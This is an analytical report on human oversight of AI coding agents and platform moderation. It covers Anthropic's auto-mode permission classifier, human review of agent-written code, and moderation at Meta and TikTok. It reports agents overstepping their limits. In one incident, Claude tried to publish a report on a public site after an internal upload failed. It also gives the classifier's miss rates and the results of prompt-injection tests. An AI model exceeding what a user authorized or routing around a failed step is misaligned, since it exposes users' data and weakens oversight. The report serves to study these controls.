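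The study is less informative about how the classifier performs in ordinary work, where accidents are often subtler. Its commands were clearly dangerous, and because they were swapped in from outside, they may also have fit badly with the user's request, which the classifier checks among other things. In the March tests, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic called auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" on high-stakes systems.

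Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that used manual approval with those that used auto mode. All were flagged by its safety systems and came from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

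These percentages don't show that auto mode caused less harm. Sessions weren't randomly assigned to a mode, and people may choose manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make it look worse than it is. Vorwerck describes a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto who switches from auto mode to manual approval when a session touches live infrastructure.

Both figures are also percentages of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual-approval sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto-mode sessions, about six of the flagged manual-approval sessions would be harmful. About seven of the flagged auto-mode sessions would be, even though auto mode has the lower percentage. Anthropic did not report how often it flagged each kind of session, so the comparison is at most weak support for the controlled study.

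The 0.4% false-alarm rate comes from 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's own employees, whose projects and habits may suit the classifier unusually well. At Gusto, about 10% of sessions included at least one block, but this figure can't be used to check Anthropic's because it counts sessions instead of actions and doesn't separate mistaken blocks from correct ones.

Anthropic also paid for two outside tests. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to strengthen it. Trajectory Labs tried to hijack the agent with instructions hidden in material it read, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But an average of only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the safeguards off, so this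 result mostly reflects the models' own resistance and is weak evidence of how well the classifier works.

Independent researchers have found much higher error rates on requests that leave the agent's authority unclear. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code tasks such as cleaning up old files, where the aim was clear but the user had not specified which items the agent could touch. Auto mode allowed most of the actions that exceeded what the user had authorized and blocked many legitimate ones. Some of the actions it wrongly allowed were file edits, which the classifier does not review. The researchers stress that their rates are not comparable with Anthropic's because they deliberately chose difficult cases.

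*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested newer versions of Claude Code and two competing products on the same tasks in November. All three automated checks still let through more than half of the actions that exceeded the user's authority. Using a stronger model for the check did not reliably help.

Other critics object to the arrangement itself. Mykola Kondratiuk, a director at the games company Playtika, points out that the AI now approves actions as well as taking them (InfoQ, 2026). Anthropic partly addresses this by hiding the agent's explanations from the classifier, so they can't influence its decision. This would not help if both models failed to recognize the same risk.

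The day after the August announcement, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted on his blog that auto mode is better than constant approvals, but noted that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He asked for more independent confirmation of the results against hidden instructions, and prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. Limiting access this way takes effort to set up, but then protects the user without relying on anyone to notice a bad command.

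### Fewer and larger questions

If a classifier handles routine approvals, people could spend their attention on other work, such as reviewing the actions it blocks. At the error rates from Anthropic's March tests, a classifier screening 10,000 actions, 20 of them dangerous, would block about 17 dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. A person reviewing the blocks would have 57 decisions to make, about 30% of them about dangerous actions. Under manual approval, the same person would face 10,000 prompts, 0.2% of them for dangerous actions. Answering them at five seconds each would take almost 14 hours, and at the testers' catch rate the person would stop about three of the 20 dangerous actions. People also tend to miss very rare targets, and dangerous actions would not be that rare among the blocked ones.

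Claude Code can also ask users to approve plans. In plan mode, the agent studies the code and writes a proposal, which the user can approve, edit or send back. Users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual prompts. A plan explains the purpose of the work, which users probably understand better than the details of a shell command. They also read it before the work begins instead of in the middle of something else.

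The gap doesn't prove that people read plans more carefully, because a plan contains many decisions and a user who dislikes any one of them may send the whole plan back. If users objected to each decision at the same 3% rate as they reject prompts, they would reject a plan with 16 independent decisions 39% of the time. Many rejections are probably requests for a different design, with no danger involved. To find out whether plans make oversight safer, researchers would have to hide a dangerous step in some plans and count how many users notice. But even if users read plans no more carefully than prompts, one plan draws as many objections as 16 separate prompts and interrupts the user only once.

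Plans can't cover what an agent improvises later. In one incident at Anthropic, after an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead, and the classifier blocked it. A user who had approved a plan for the internal upload would have had no reason to expect this, so plan approval works best alongside a check on individual actions.

Users can also help the classifier by stating what they permit. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. A request to "clean up" a proposed code change, for example, does not authorise the agent to overwrite its history. Even a stronger classifier can't reliably infer from a vague request what the user meant it to cover.

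Yang and colleagues tested this by adding one sentence to each request, stating which environment, owner and part of the software the agent could affect. All three products missed far fewer harmful actions and blocked fewer legitimate ones. When the agents repeated the complete tasks with the added sentence, none proposed an action outside the stated limits. This is probably the best use of a user's attention in any of these studies, since one sentence improved both the agent's behaviour and the check on it. But the researchers took their sentences from the benchmark's answer key, whereas real users would have to think of the right limits themselves and would sometimes forget one.

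Some decisions may still warrant a prompt. Auto mode lets users write "ask rules", which force a prompt for chosen commands. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, whom Vorwerck interviewed, leaves auto mode when Claude reviews a colleague's code, to read each comment before it goes out. In the February study, only 0.8% of agents' actions on Anthropic's public interface for developers appeared irreversible, by Claude's own classification. Asking about those alone would produce roughly eight prompts per thousand actions. Most of these actions would still be harmless, such as an ordinary email to a customer, so people could start approving them by habit too. But it would take people much longer to see their first fifty prompts.

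## Reviewing software written by AI agents

A developer who lets an agent work without approval prompts can still check the result. On most teams this happens through a pull request, a proposed set of changes that someone reviews before merging it into the shared code. The reviewer judges one finished piece of work instead of dozens of commands, and can test it and take time over it. But nothing shows the reviewer where in the change a mistake might be.

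### Defects that pass the checks

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people find such mistakes. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each completed six short tasks with a coding agent, which wrote one function per task. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it contained a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. In the remaining two the code failed the checks, and a comment pointed to the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

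Participants readily identified the visible failures, as expected, since they needed a passing result to hand in the work. They fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). This is almost three times the rate at which Anthropic's testers blocked dangerous commands, but participants took much longer, about eight minutes per function, including time working with the agent.

Participants' confidence was almost useless as a warning of failure. They rated how sure they were that the code met every requirement, and their ratings averaged 4.13 out of 5 on tasks with silent defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to fix the defect, they gave a 4 or a 5. On the hardest task, only one person in twelve succeeded, yet average confidence was 4.08. A company that asked for a second opinion only when the first reviewer felt unsure would miss most of these failures.

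The 39% could be too high or too low for professional work. Two thirds of the tasks contained some defect, and after three tasks the researchers showed participants how they had done. The share of silent defects participants fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Real reviewers seldom get such quick feedback, and they see fewer defects, which tends to make people miss more of them. But one participant admitted putting in less effort because the tasks felt low-stakes. Skill also seemed to matter, though the groups were small. The six beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

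### Why running tests was not enough

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three things that people might mean by oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they checked. Behavioural oversight is what they can be seen doing, such as reading code, running it or asking the agent questions. Effective oversight is whether they found the defect and fixed it. The participants did plenty of visible checking, but much of it could not have exposed the defect:

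| Stage reached | Tasks with silent defects (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the compulsory one | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted test, so 34 of the 43 failures happened because the participant never produced evidence that would have revealed the defect. In five others, the evidence was on the screen but the participant misread it. In the remaining four, the participant recognized the defect but failed to fix it.

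One task was to add up a member's charges, refunds and cancellations. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant could sensibly test a cancelled charge and get the right answer. A charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed the error, because the total should have been zero. A test that passes whether or not a defect is present gives no information about that defect, however many times someone runs it.

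Visible activity did not reliably show who was checking well. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, although some of the extra time must have gone to repairing the defect. They were also not typing for 62% of the time on the successful tasks, compared with 43% on the others, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A manager who counted clicks, test runs or comments could easily reward the wrong reviewers. Asking participants how thoroughly they had checked was more useful than asking how confident they were, at least when comparing one person's answers across tasks.

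A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This pattern is consistent with automation complacency, but the 1 of 11 result comes from six people, and overall participants did no better after a visible failure than before one.

### The shortcuts developers take

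Before the agent starts, professional developers try to reduce how much checking its work will need. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, and drafted plans with it. They also split large jobs into small pieces that they could test separately. Some wrote the few crucial lines themselves and left the agent to fill in the rest.

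The developers relied on four shortcuts when reviewing finished code. They treated the agent's plan as an accurate record of what it had done, and passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed files and summaries for anything odd. When they didn't know the subject, they tended to trust the agent. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that the code "looked legit".

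The developers had understandable reasons for taking shortcuts. The agents produced a great deal of code, and several interviewees found it slower to read than their own because they had not worked through the problem themselves. Developers also reviewed more carefully when the stakes were higher. One approved every line of code that other systems would depend on, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to work that nobody could check completely.

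Still, some of these shortcuts are much riskier than others. Skimming a prototype is fairly safe because little is lost if it fails. Reviewers who trust the agent on unfamiliar material check least where they are least likely to notice a mistake by chance. Relying on tests is only as safe as the tests, and one interviewee proposed going further, with people reviewing the tests very carefully and never looking at the code. That could save a lot of reading, but human judgment would then go mainly into choosing tests that reveal defects, which participants in the experiment managed in only about half of the tasks with silent defects.

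### How much code a person can inspect

The best-known figures on reading speed come from a study at the networking company Cisco by SmartBear, a vendor of code-review software. According to AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, reviewers should look at no more than about 200 lines at once, with a maximum of 400, and read fewer than 500 lines an hour. Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, reported that reviewers did best at about 300 lines an hour or less and that their effectiveness dropped steeply after about an hour. According to a passage quoted on the blog mikeconley.ca, apparently from the same study, reviewers who read faster than 450 lines an hour found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases.

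These limits are less precise than they appear. The study counted the defects that reviewers found but not the ones they missed, so it did not measure what share they caught. Some fast reviews may have found little because the code was simple and sound, rather than because the reviewers missed defects. Planting known defects in the code would have shown which explanation was right.

Even if these figures are only rough guides, an agent can easily write code faster than a person can review it. In *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?*, an article from Google's cloud business, Boonstra (2026) describes watching an agent produce a thousand lines by lunchtime. At 400 lines an hour, a reviewer would need two and a half hours to read them, spread over at least three sittings if concentration lasts about an hour. A developer who ran two such agents every morning would create five hours of reading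 a day.

### When changes outnumber reviewers

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to help double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and the median pull request had grown from 35 to 61 lines, but there were only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them.

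| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

The percentages understate the change because the total grew so much. For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, 61 had no written comment from a human reviewer. In a later period of the same length there were 310, and about 245 of them had none, four times as many as before. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. The amount of close review each person does seems to have stayed almost fixed as the number of pull requests grew.

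An approval without comment can follow a careful reading, since good code may need no correction. The company's quality figures also give some reassurance. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely than usual to follow AI-written work with a bug fix. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The figures don't rule out a slow decline, because they miss defects that nobody has noticed yet. And with three times the volume, a nearly constant share still means that developers had to undo nearly three times as many changes.

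At the company, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer than others to get from the first human review to merging, after adjusting for author, month and size. Toward the end of the study, the company began to address its backlog by sending many changes through automated review and approval instead of human review.

Reviewers elsewhere describe the same pressure. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 people at a large multinational software company, where the median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on reviews. About 35% said that at least half the time they were less thorough than they wanted to be. Asked how this had changed since AI-assisted coding arrived, 47% said it had become more common and 19% said it had become rarer. More than half felt more drained by reviewing. One interviewee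 said that colleagues in a rush "want an approval, they don't want a review".

Only 9% of the people invited responded, and those with complaints may have been more likely to do so. Even so, far more respondents said that pull request descriptions lacked necessary context less often than said they lacked it more often, possibly because AI is good at writing descriptions. A harder problem was that authors were less often able to explain their own changes. Reviewers who once only lightly checked a trusted colleague's work could no longer tell how much of it the colleague had understood.

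Companies that sell software tools tell similar stories, with weaker evidence:

| Vendor | Reported by | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Faros AI | *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) | Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, and review time rose 91% |
| Smartsheet | Stack Overflow's *Coding agents are giving everyone decision fatigue* | One engineer wrote seven times as much code as anyone else on the team, and six colleagues spent most of their time reviewing it |
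| Google | Boonstra | Developers facing constant small approvals began to click "Approve" reflexively |

The Faros AI figures cover more than 10,000 developers, while the other two accounts are anecdotes from single teams. All three vendors have a commercial interest in the subject, so the study by He and colleagues is better evidence. The company they studied gave them its records but took no part in the analysis.

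The volume is even greater at the largest firms. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, handles nearly 10,000 pull requests a week, according to AAIF, an industry foundation that was promoting a conference talk by the company. If each were 61 lines long, the median in the study, and people read 400 lines an hour, reading them all once would take about 1,500 hours a week, or full-time work for 38 people. The real figure is probably much higher, since a few enormous changes can contain most of the lines. A big company could afford 38 readers, but they would also need to know the code well.

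### One person on both sides of the review

Many teams rely on a second person to catch what the first one missed, but that second person is often absent when agents write the code. Raida (2026), in *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects*, examined 25,264 pull requests that agents wrote for popular open-source projects between May and July 2025. The paper reports that a single person both reviewed the agent's work and committed code to it in 78.9% of them, though its count of 19,488 such cases gives 77.1%. Committing means adding code to the proposed change, so this figure does not show who merged it.

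*Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) reports that the account that submitted the change also merged it in 77.5% of merged agent pull requests, compared with 57.6% of human ones. A single human check on an agent's work is still done by someone other than the author. However, the person who assigned the task is badly placed to notice that the request was vague or mistaken, because the agent's work may match exactly what they had in mind.

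Maintainers can also be stricter with agents than with people. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared agents' and humans' fixes for slow software in the same projects. Among pull requests that no third party had approved, 12% of the agents' were merged, compared with 61% of the humans', mostly because human authors merged their own. In one project, an agent's proposal to delete two lines stalled. Four weeks later a developer proposed deleting the same two lines, got approval in seven minutes and merged the change seven minutes after that.

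It is hard to tell from public pull request records how closely anyone read the code. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), 288 of 364 merged agent pull requests (79%) showed no exchange of corrections and no edits by a reviewer. But corrections or reviewer edits appeared in 29 of 49 merged pull requests from GitHub's Copilot and only 1 of 167 from OpenAI's Codex. A gap this large probably reflects where in the process people make corrections, for example before opening the pull request, more than how careful they are.

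The record can even misstate what a reviewer decided. *Who Approved This?* (2026) describes a financial technology startup that began requiring approval from someone other than the author. The rule raised the share of pull requests on which reviewers asked for changes from 2.7% to 5.2%. But one engineer approved two agent-built changes on the condition that someone first fix a misleading figure. The platform logged ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged without the fix. Boonstra's team at Google also gives conditional approvals, but the condition is that the tests pass, which software can enforce.

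### Making authors do more of the checking

Automated review is the obvious way to reduce the load on human reviewers, and most of the reviewers Newman and colleagues surveyed already used AI to help. Of those users, 78% thought it improved the quality of their reviewing and 68% thought it made them faster, yet they found it no easier to keep up than non-users did. This doesn't show that the tools fail, because overloaded reviewers may be the most likely to adopt them. But 54% said the AI's comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 46% worried as often that relying on it had made their own review insufficient.

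Respondents favoured better preparation over more reviewers when asked which other measures helped most. Self-review by the author before submission was among the top two choices for 27% of them, and a clearer account of what the author intended was for 26%. Only 11% chose assigning more people or hours. These are opinions, and nobody measured whether the code changes had fewer defects afterwards.

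A stranger can use an AI agent to produce a contribution to an open-source project in minutes, leaving volunteers to work out whether it is any good. In the survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 60.7% of reviewers called low-effort AI-generated pull requests from newcomers a problem, and 25.9% called them a major one. Organisations have adopted opposite rules on human review. Newman and colleagues report that guidelines from Debian, a volunteer-built operating system, and OWASP, a software security organisation, require human review of every pull request. StrongDM, a company that builds software with agents, instructs its agents that people must not review the code.

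Requiring every author to check the agent's work first would shift some of the review work back to the person who created it. This alone might not catch many defects, since participants in the silent-defect experiment almost always did some extra checking and still missed most of them. Authors could instead name the requirement most likely to fail and supply a test that would expose the failure, such as a charge followed by an equal refund. A reviewer can judge in a minute or two whether the test is relevant, and software can rerun it every time the agent changes the code.

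## Content moderation on large platforms

Social media companies faced the same problem as software teams, but years earlier and at a far greater volume. Content moderation means deciding which posts, videos and accounts may stay on a platform, and users upload much more than people can check. TikTok removed about 175 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, roughly 0.5% of everything uploaded, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. That implies about 35 billion uploads in three months. Checking each one for 20 seconds would take about 430,000 full-time workers.

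Much of the public evidence on moderation exists because of the Digital Services Act (DSA), a European Union law that requires platforms to publish figures on their moderation. Platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU must give extra detail, such as how many moderators they have for each official EU language.

### How a post reaches a moderator

Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which covers the first half of 2025, describes how Facebook moderates posts. If someone uploads a photo with a caption insulting an ethnic group, software checks whether the account is posting too fast to be run by a person, and compares the photo, text and links with known violations. An AI model estimates how likely the post is to break a rule. The system can then leave the post alone, show it to fewer people, remove it, or send it to a human reviewer. User reports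 also add posts to the reviewers' queue.

Facebook ranks that queue by severity, how fast a post is spreading, and how likely it is to break the rules. Meta doesn't give the formula, but a simple version would multiply the three. Suppose two posts are equally severe. One has a 20% chance of breaking the rules and an expected 100,000 views, and the other has a 90% chance and 50 views. The first would produce 20,000 expected views of a violation and the second 45, so the reviewer should see the first post sooner, even though it is less likely to break the rules. Under this ranking, a post with a tiny audience can wait a long time, even if it seriously harms the one person it targets. A developer answering an agent's permission prompts has no such ranking, because the prompts arrive in whatever order the agent acts.

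Reviewers often specialise in a region or a type of rule, and some have a tool that highlights slurs. A reviewer who removes a post also records which rule it broke. Meta uses these records to train its software, so one judgment can affect many later posts.

Meta then audits random samples of decisions by both reviewers and software. Before engineers let a new tool remove anything, they have it log what it would have done, and people assess the results. After launch, the engineers watch for unusual numbers of removals or successful appeals.

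The person who posted the photo can appeal, and so can a user who reported it if Facebook left it up. Anyone still dissatisfied may be able to go to the Oversight Board, a panel that reviews some of Meta's decisions, or to an independent dispute body or a court.

### What people still decide

Facebook removed 23.8 million pieces of ordinary user content in the EU in those six months. Software made 81% of the removals, or 66% excluding spam. It removed 99% of the spam and 94% of the nudity, but only 49% of the hateful conduct, 15% of the bullying and 11% of the threats and incitement to violence. Human reviewers mostly judge posts whose meaning depends on who is talking to whom.

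Meta lists 7,932 reviewers for the EU's official languages, but those working in widely spoken languages such as Spanish and Portuguese also cover other parts of the world. Another 4,600 reviewers worldwide handle material that needs no language skills, such as nudity. Both groups review content on Facebook and Instagram.

| Language | Reviewers | Automated removals on Facebook later reversed |
|---|---|---|
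| German | 635 | 18.5% |
| Italian | 343 | 23.1% |
| Polish | 135 | 9.7% |
| Danish | 23 | 16.2% |
| Latvian | 3 | 10.2% |
| Maltese | 1 | 24.7% |
| Irish | 0 | 6.3% |

A platform with a large total workforce can still have too few reviewers for small languages. Germany has about 52,000 Facebook users for each German-speaking reviewer, while Latvia has about 367,000 for each Latvian-speaking one. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes four or five full-time staff, so a language with three reviewers can't have continuous coverage.

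Reversal rates are not higher for languages with fewer reviewers, but a decision is reversed only if someone notices the mistake and someone else agrees. Irish has one of the lowest reversal rates and no dedicated reviewers. Its automated removals may be unusually accurate, or mistakes in Irish may go uncorrected.

### Decisions per moderator

Social Media Today reports that TikTok removed around 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, and had 3,738 moderators there. This gives a rough workload:

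Removals involving a person = 104 million × 5.9% ≈ 6.1 million

Removals per moderator = 6.1 million ÷ 3,738 ≈ 1,640

Removals per working day = 1,640 ÷ 125 ≈ 13

Thirteen removals a day understates a moderator's workload because it leaves out posts the moderator examined and left up, along with appeals and audits. For comparison, users sent Facebook about 654,000 notices of allegedly illegal content, which Meta reviews manually, and 19% led to a removal or a restriction. If TikTok's moderators also removed about a fifth of the posts they reviewed, each would make 66 decisions a day and could spend over six minutes on each. If they removed one post in fifty, each would make about 660 decisions a day and have 38 seconds for each.

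Reviewers' pace depends mainly on how many harmless posts the software sends them. Platforms disclose little about this work. Meta's report gives no time per decision and no error rate for its reviewers. Meta audits them against its "expectations for policy enforcement" but doesn't state what accuracy it expects. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether reviewers become less accurate as their load rises, though Meta could find out by comparing its audit results with the length of each reviewer's queue.

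TikTok's moderation workforce in the EU has shrunk by 41% since the first half of 2024, when it had 6,354 moderators, according to Kroet (2024), in *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight*. The remaining moderators' workload may have risen or fallen. TikTok removed 21.2 million items in the second half of 2024, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok’s latest EU report reveals content removals and user growth*, but later totals aren't comparable because they include comments.

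### The strain on moderators

Moderating content is repetitive and, unlike watching a clock hand or reading code, can also be distressing. Meta acknowledges that reviewers sometimes have to look at graphic material. Many of them work for outside companies, which Meta's contracts require to provide psychological support, including individual and group sessions and a 24-hour service.

In *Scola v. Facebook*, American moderators alleged that their work had given them post-traumatic stress disorder, and in 2020 the company agreed to pay $52 million to settle the case. The settlement doesn't establish how common the disorder is among moderators. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) recounts that critics have also called Sama, which long supplied Meta with moderators in Kenya, a "sweatshop" over its treatment of poorly paid staff.

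Distress harms moderators and also limits the attention available for review. An employer can't safely add hours of review by asking the same moderators to watch more violence, and it loses their experience when they leave. Reviewers of allegedly illegal content at Meta get several weeks of training. If training took four weeks and the average reviewer stayed a year, about 8% of paid time would go to training.

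According to RTÉ, Meta said in March 2026 that repetitive review of graphic content was better suited to AI. If AI took over this work, moderators would see less of the worst material, but they would probably also see fewer easy cases, which could make their remaining hours more demanding.

### What the accuracy figures measure

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the DSA filings of eight large platforms for the second half of 2025. Platforms must report three measures for their automated systems. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct. Precision is the share of flagged items that broke the rules. Recall is the share of rule-breaking items that the system flagged.

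| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| YouTube (user content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

YouTube's row shows why accuracy is a poor guide when violations are rare. Taken at face value, the three figures imply that about 1.1% of items broke the rules. Software that never flagged anything would have been right about the other 98.9% and had the same accuracy score. Facebook's perfect score is rounded, so Facebook could have missed almost half of all violations and still received it.

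Highly precise moderation can also include many mistakes. If TikTok's 97.6% precision still applied in the first half of 2026, its software wrongly removed about 2.3 million items in the EU. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items people post on Facebook and Instagram each quarter. That could mean up to 100 million mistakes for every 100 billion items. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* gives total removals as less than 1% of content. If both figures were near their limits, about one removal in ten would be wrong.

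These numbers come from the platforms themselves and don't always agree with each other. Platforms must also file a record of each decision in a public EU database. Trujillo and colleagues compared the platforms' reports with the database, counting removals and other restrictions that platforms imposed on their own initiative under their own rules. They found 259 million in TikTok's report but 169 million in the database. For user content on YouTube, they found 30 million in the report but 170,000 in the database. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automation yet marked none of their database records as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its decisions as made without automation, even though it often acted almost instantly. Figures for the automated share are therefore rough, especially when used to compare platforms.

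Even a careful audit depends on the people who decide what counts as a violation. Meta has reviewers label samples of content to estimate how much prohibited material users see. In late 2025 the estimate for nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the apparent increase to better reviewer training and changes in how reviewers work, rather than to a change in what people posted. Reviewers may just have become stricter, but if the new labels are right, they had been missing about a third of the violations in their samples. Violations made up around one in a thousand items, and people tend to miss targets that rare.

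### Replacing moderators with language models

Meta has used AI to find spam and abuse for years. In 2026 it began shifting more work from human reviewers to tools built on large language models, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* that AI was doing half of Meta's content review by June. The company aimed to pass 90% for some types of content by the end of the year, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026).

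*TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) describes layoffs at TikTok and Meta that affected hundreds of workers in Ireland and Spain as both companies turned to AI and moved some of the work elsewhere. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that dismissed TikTok moderators were fighting the cuts in November.

Meta defends the change with its own tests. It told the Guardian that the new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people on average while finding 10% more violations. The comparison is useful because it sets the software against real moderators instead of a perfect one. But a 13% reduction could mean that errors fell from 10% of decisions to 8.7%, or from 2% to 1.7%, and Meta didn't give the error rates or the costs. Results could also be poor in a language with few speakers even if the average is good.

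Several Meta employees gave the Guardian a much bleaker account, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian of AI Moderation Concerns* (2026). They said the AI has trouble with nuance, especially outside English, and often removes posts that should stay up. One described "skeleton teams" and had tried to raise a problem with a moderation team, but found that the whole team was gone. Unnamed staff at a company that is cutting jobs are not neutral witnesses, and they may mostly hear about the failures. Both accounts could still be true if the software handles ordinary posts better than the hard cases that reach employees.

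One employee also objected that faster systems can make mistakes at a greater scale. If software makes 13% fewer mistakes per decision, as Meta's figures suggest, total mistakes still rise once it makes more than about 15% more decisions than people did. Software mistakes also tend to happen at the same time. In late 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled Meta's wrongful removals. Thousands of moderators are unlikely to start making the same mistake on the same day unless someone gives them all a bad rule.

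Meta has also begun using AI to estimate how much prohibited material remains on its platforms. This could make the estimates cheaper and more consistent. But if the AI that measures violations has the same blind spots as the AI that removes them, the estimates would omit the posts that both miss. A sensible safeguard would be to have a modest number of human reviewers label random samples without seeing how the AI classified them.

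### Appeals as a way to direct attention

Meta plans to keep people on account appeals and reports to the police, according to EMARKETER's *Meta leans on AI to police content at scale*. Appeals are a good use of reviewers' limited attention because the people who file them have already done some of the work of finding mistakes. They know what their posts meant and have a reason to point out errors.

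Facebook users in the EU appealed about 2.25 million removals in the first half of 2025, and Facebook restored 786,000 items after appeals. If 5% of all removals were mistaken, rechecking 2.25 million at random would have corrected only about 113,000.

| Reason for removal | Appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Restored on appeal, as a share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 3% | 94% | 2.5% |
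| Nudity and sexual activity | 14% | 55% | 7.6% |
| Spam | 4% | 27% | 1.0% |
| Bullying and harassment | 23% | 17% | 4.0% |
| Violence and incitement | 18% | 16% | 2.8% |
| Hateful conduct | 21% | 12% | 2.5% |
| All removals | 9% | 35% | 3.3% |

(The percentages are approximate, since some appeals concern removals from before the period.)

Appeals against cybersecurity removals succeeded 94% of the time, but hardly anyone appealed, so this rate can't be applied to all the removals. A cluster of successful appeals probably points to a faulty rule or a bad entry in a list of forbidden links, and an engineer who fixes it can prevent thousands of further mistakes. Meta watches appeal rates partly to find such faults.

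Appeals also succeeded more often for nudity, where software makes most of the removals, than for bullying, where people do. The software may make more mistakes. But nudity is also easier to identify than bullying, and a second reviewer may be inclined to let the first decision stand when it is a matter of judgment.

It isn't clear how much human attention an appeal gets. The DSA forbids platforms from deciding appeals by automated means alone, but software can do much of the work under human supervision. Meta's median time for deciding appeals on Facebook and Instagram was 0.9 hours, compared with 9.2 hours for acting on users' notices of illegal content on Facebook. The difference may mean that software settles many appeals.

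Appeals work less well for harmful posts that stay up, because the author won't complain. Facebook lets the user who reported the post appeal instead. Users made about 1.9 million of these appeals over ordinary content, and Facebook removed the item in 10% of cases. Missed harms are a worse problem for AI agents. A developer whose agent can't finish a job because of a mistaken block will soon notice, but someone whose data an agent leaked may never find out that there is anything to appeal.

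People must also be able to find and use the appeal system, because a platform could lower its count of successful appeals by making the form harder to find. The European Commission has preliminarily found that Meta's systems for reporting illegal content and challenging decisions don't comply with the DSA, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

Independent dispute bodies provide some check on the platforms' own reviews. Appeals Centre Europe, which covers Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube (*Transparency Report*, 2026), received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026. It reviewed 1,400 decisions to leave up content that users had reported as hate speech, and overturned 70% of them (Euronews, 2026). People who go this far probably have unusually strong cases, so the platforms' overall error rate must be much lower. These bodies have little power.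 In the first half of 2025, they sent Meta 491 decisions about Facebook, 295 of which reversed Facebook's original decision. Meta reports carrying out the outcome in 32% of disputes.

### Anthropic's account bans

AI companies moderate too, although they mostly judge how people use a model instead of what people publish. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives figures for users it banned for breaking its policies, and an earlier edition covers the preceding six months:

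| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
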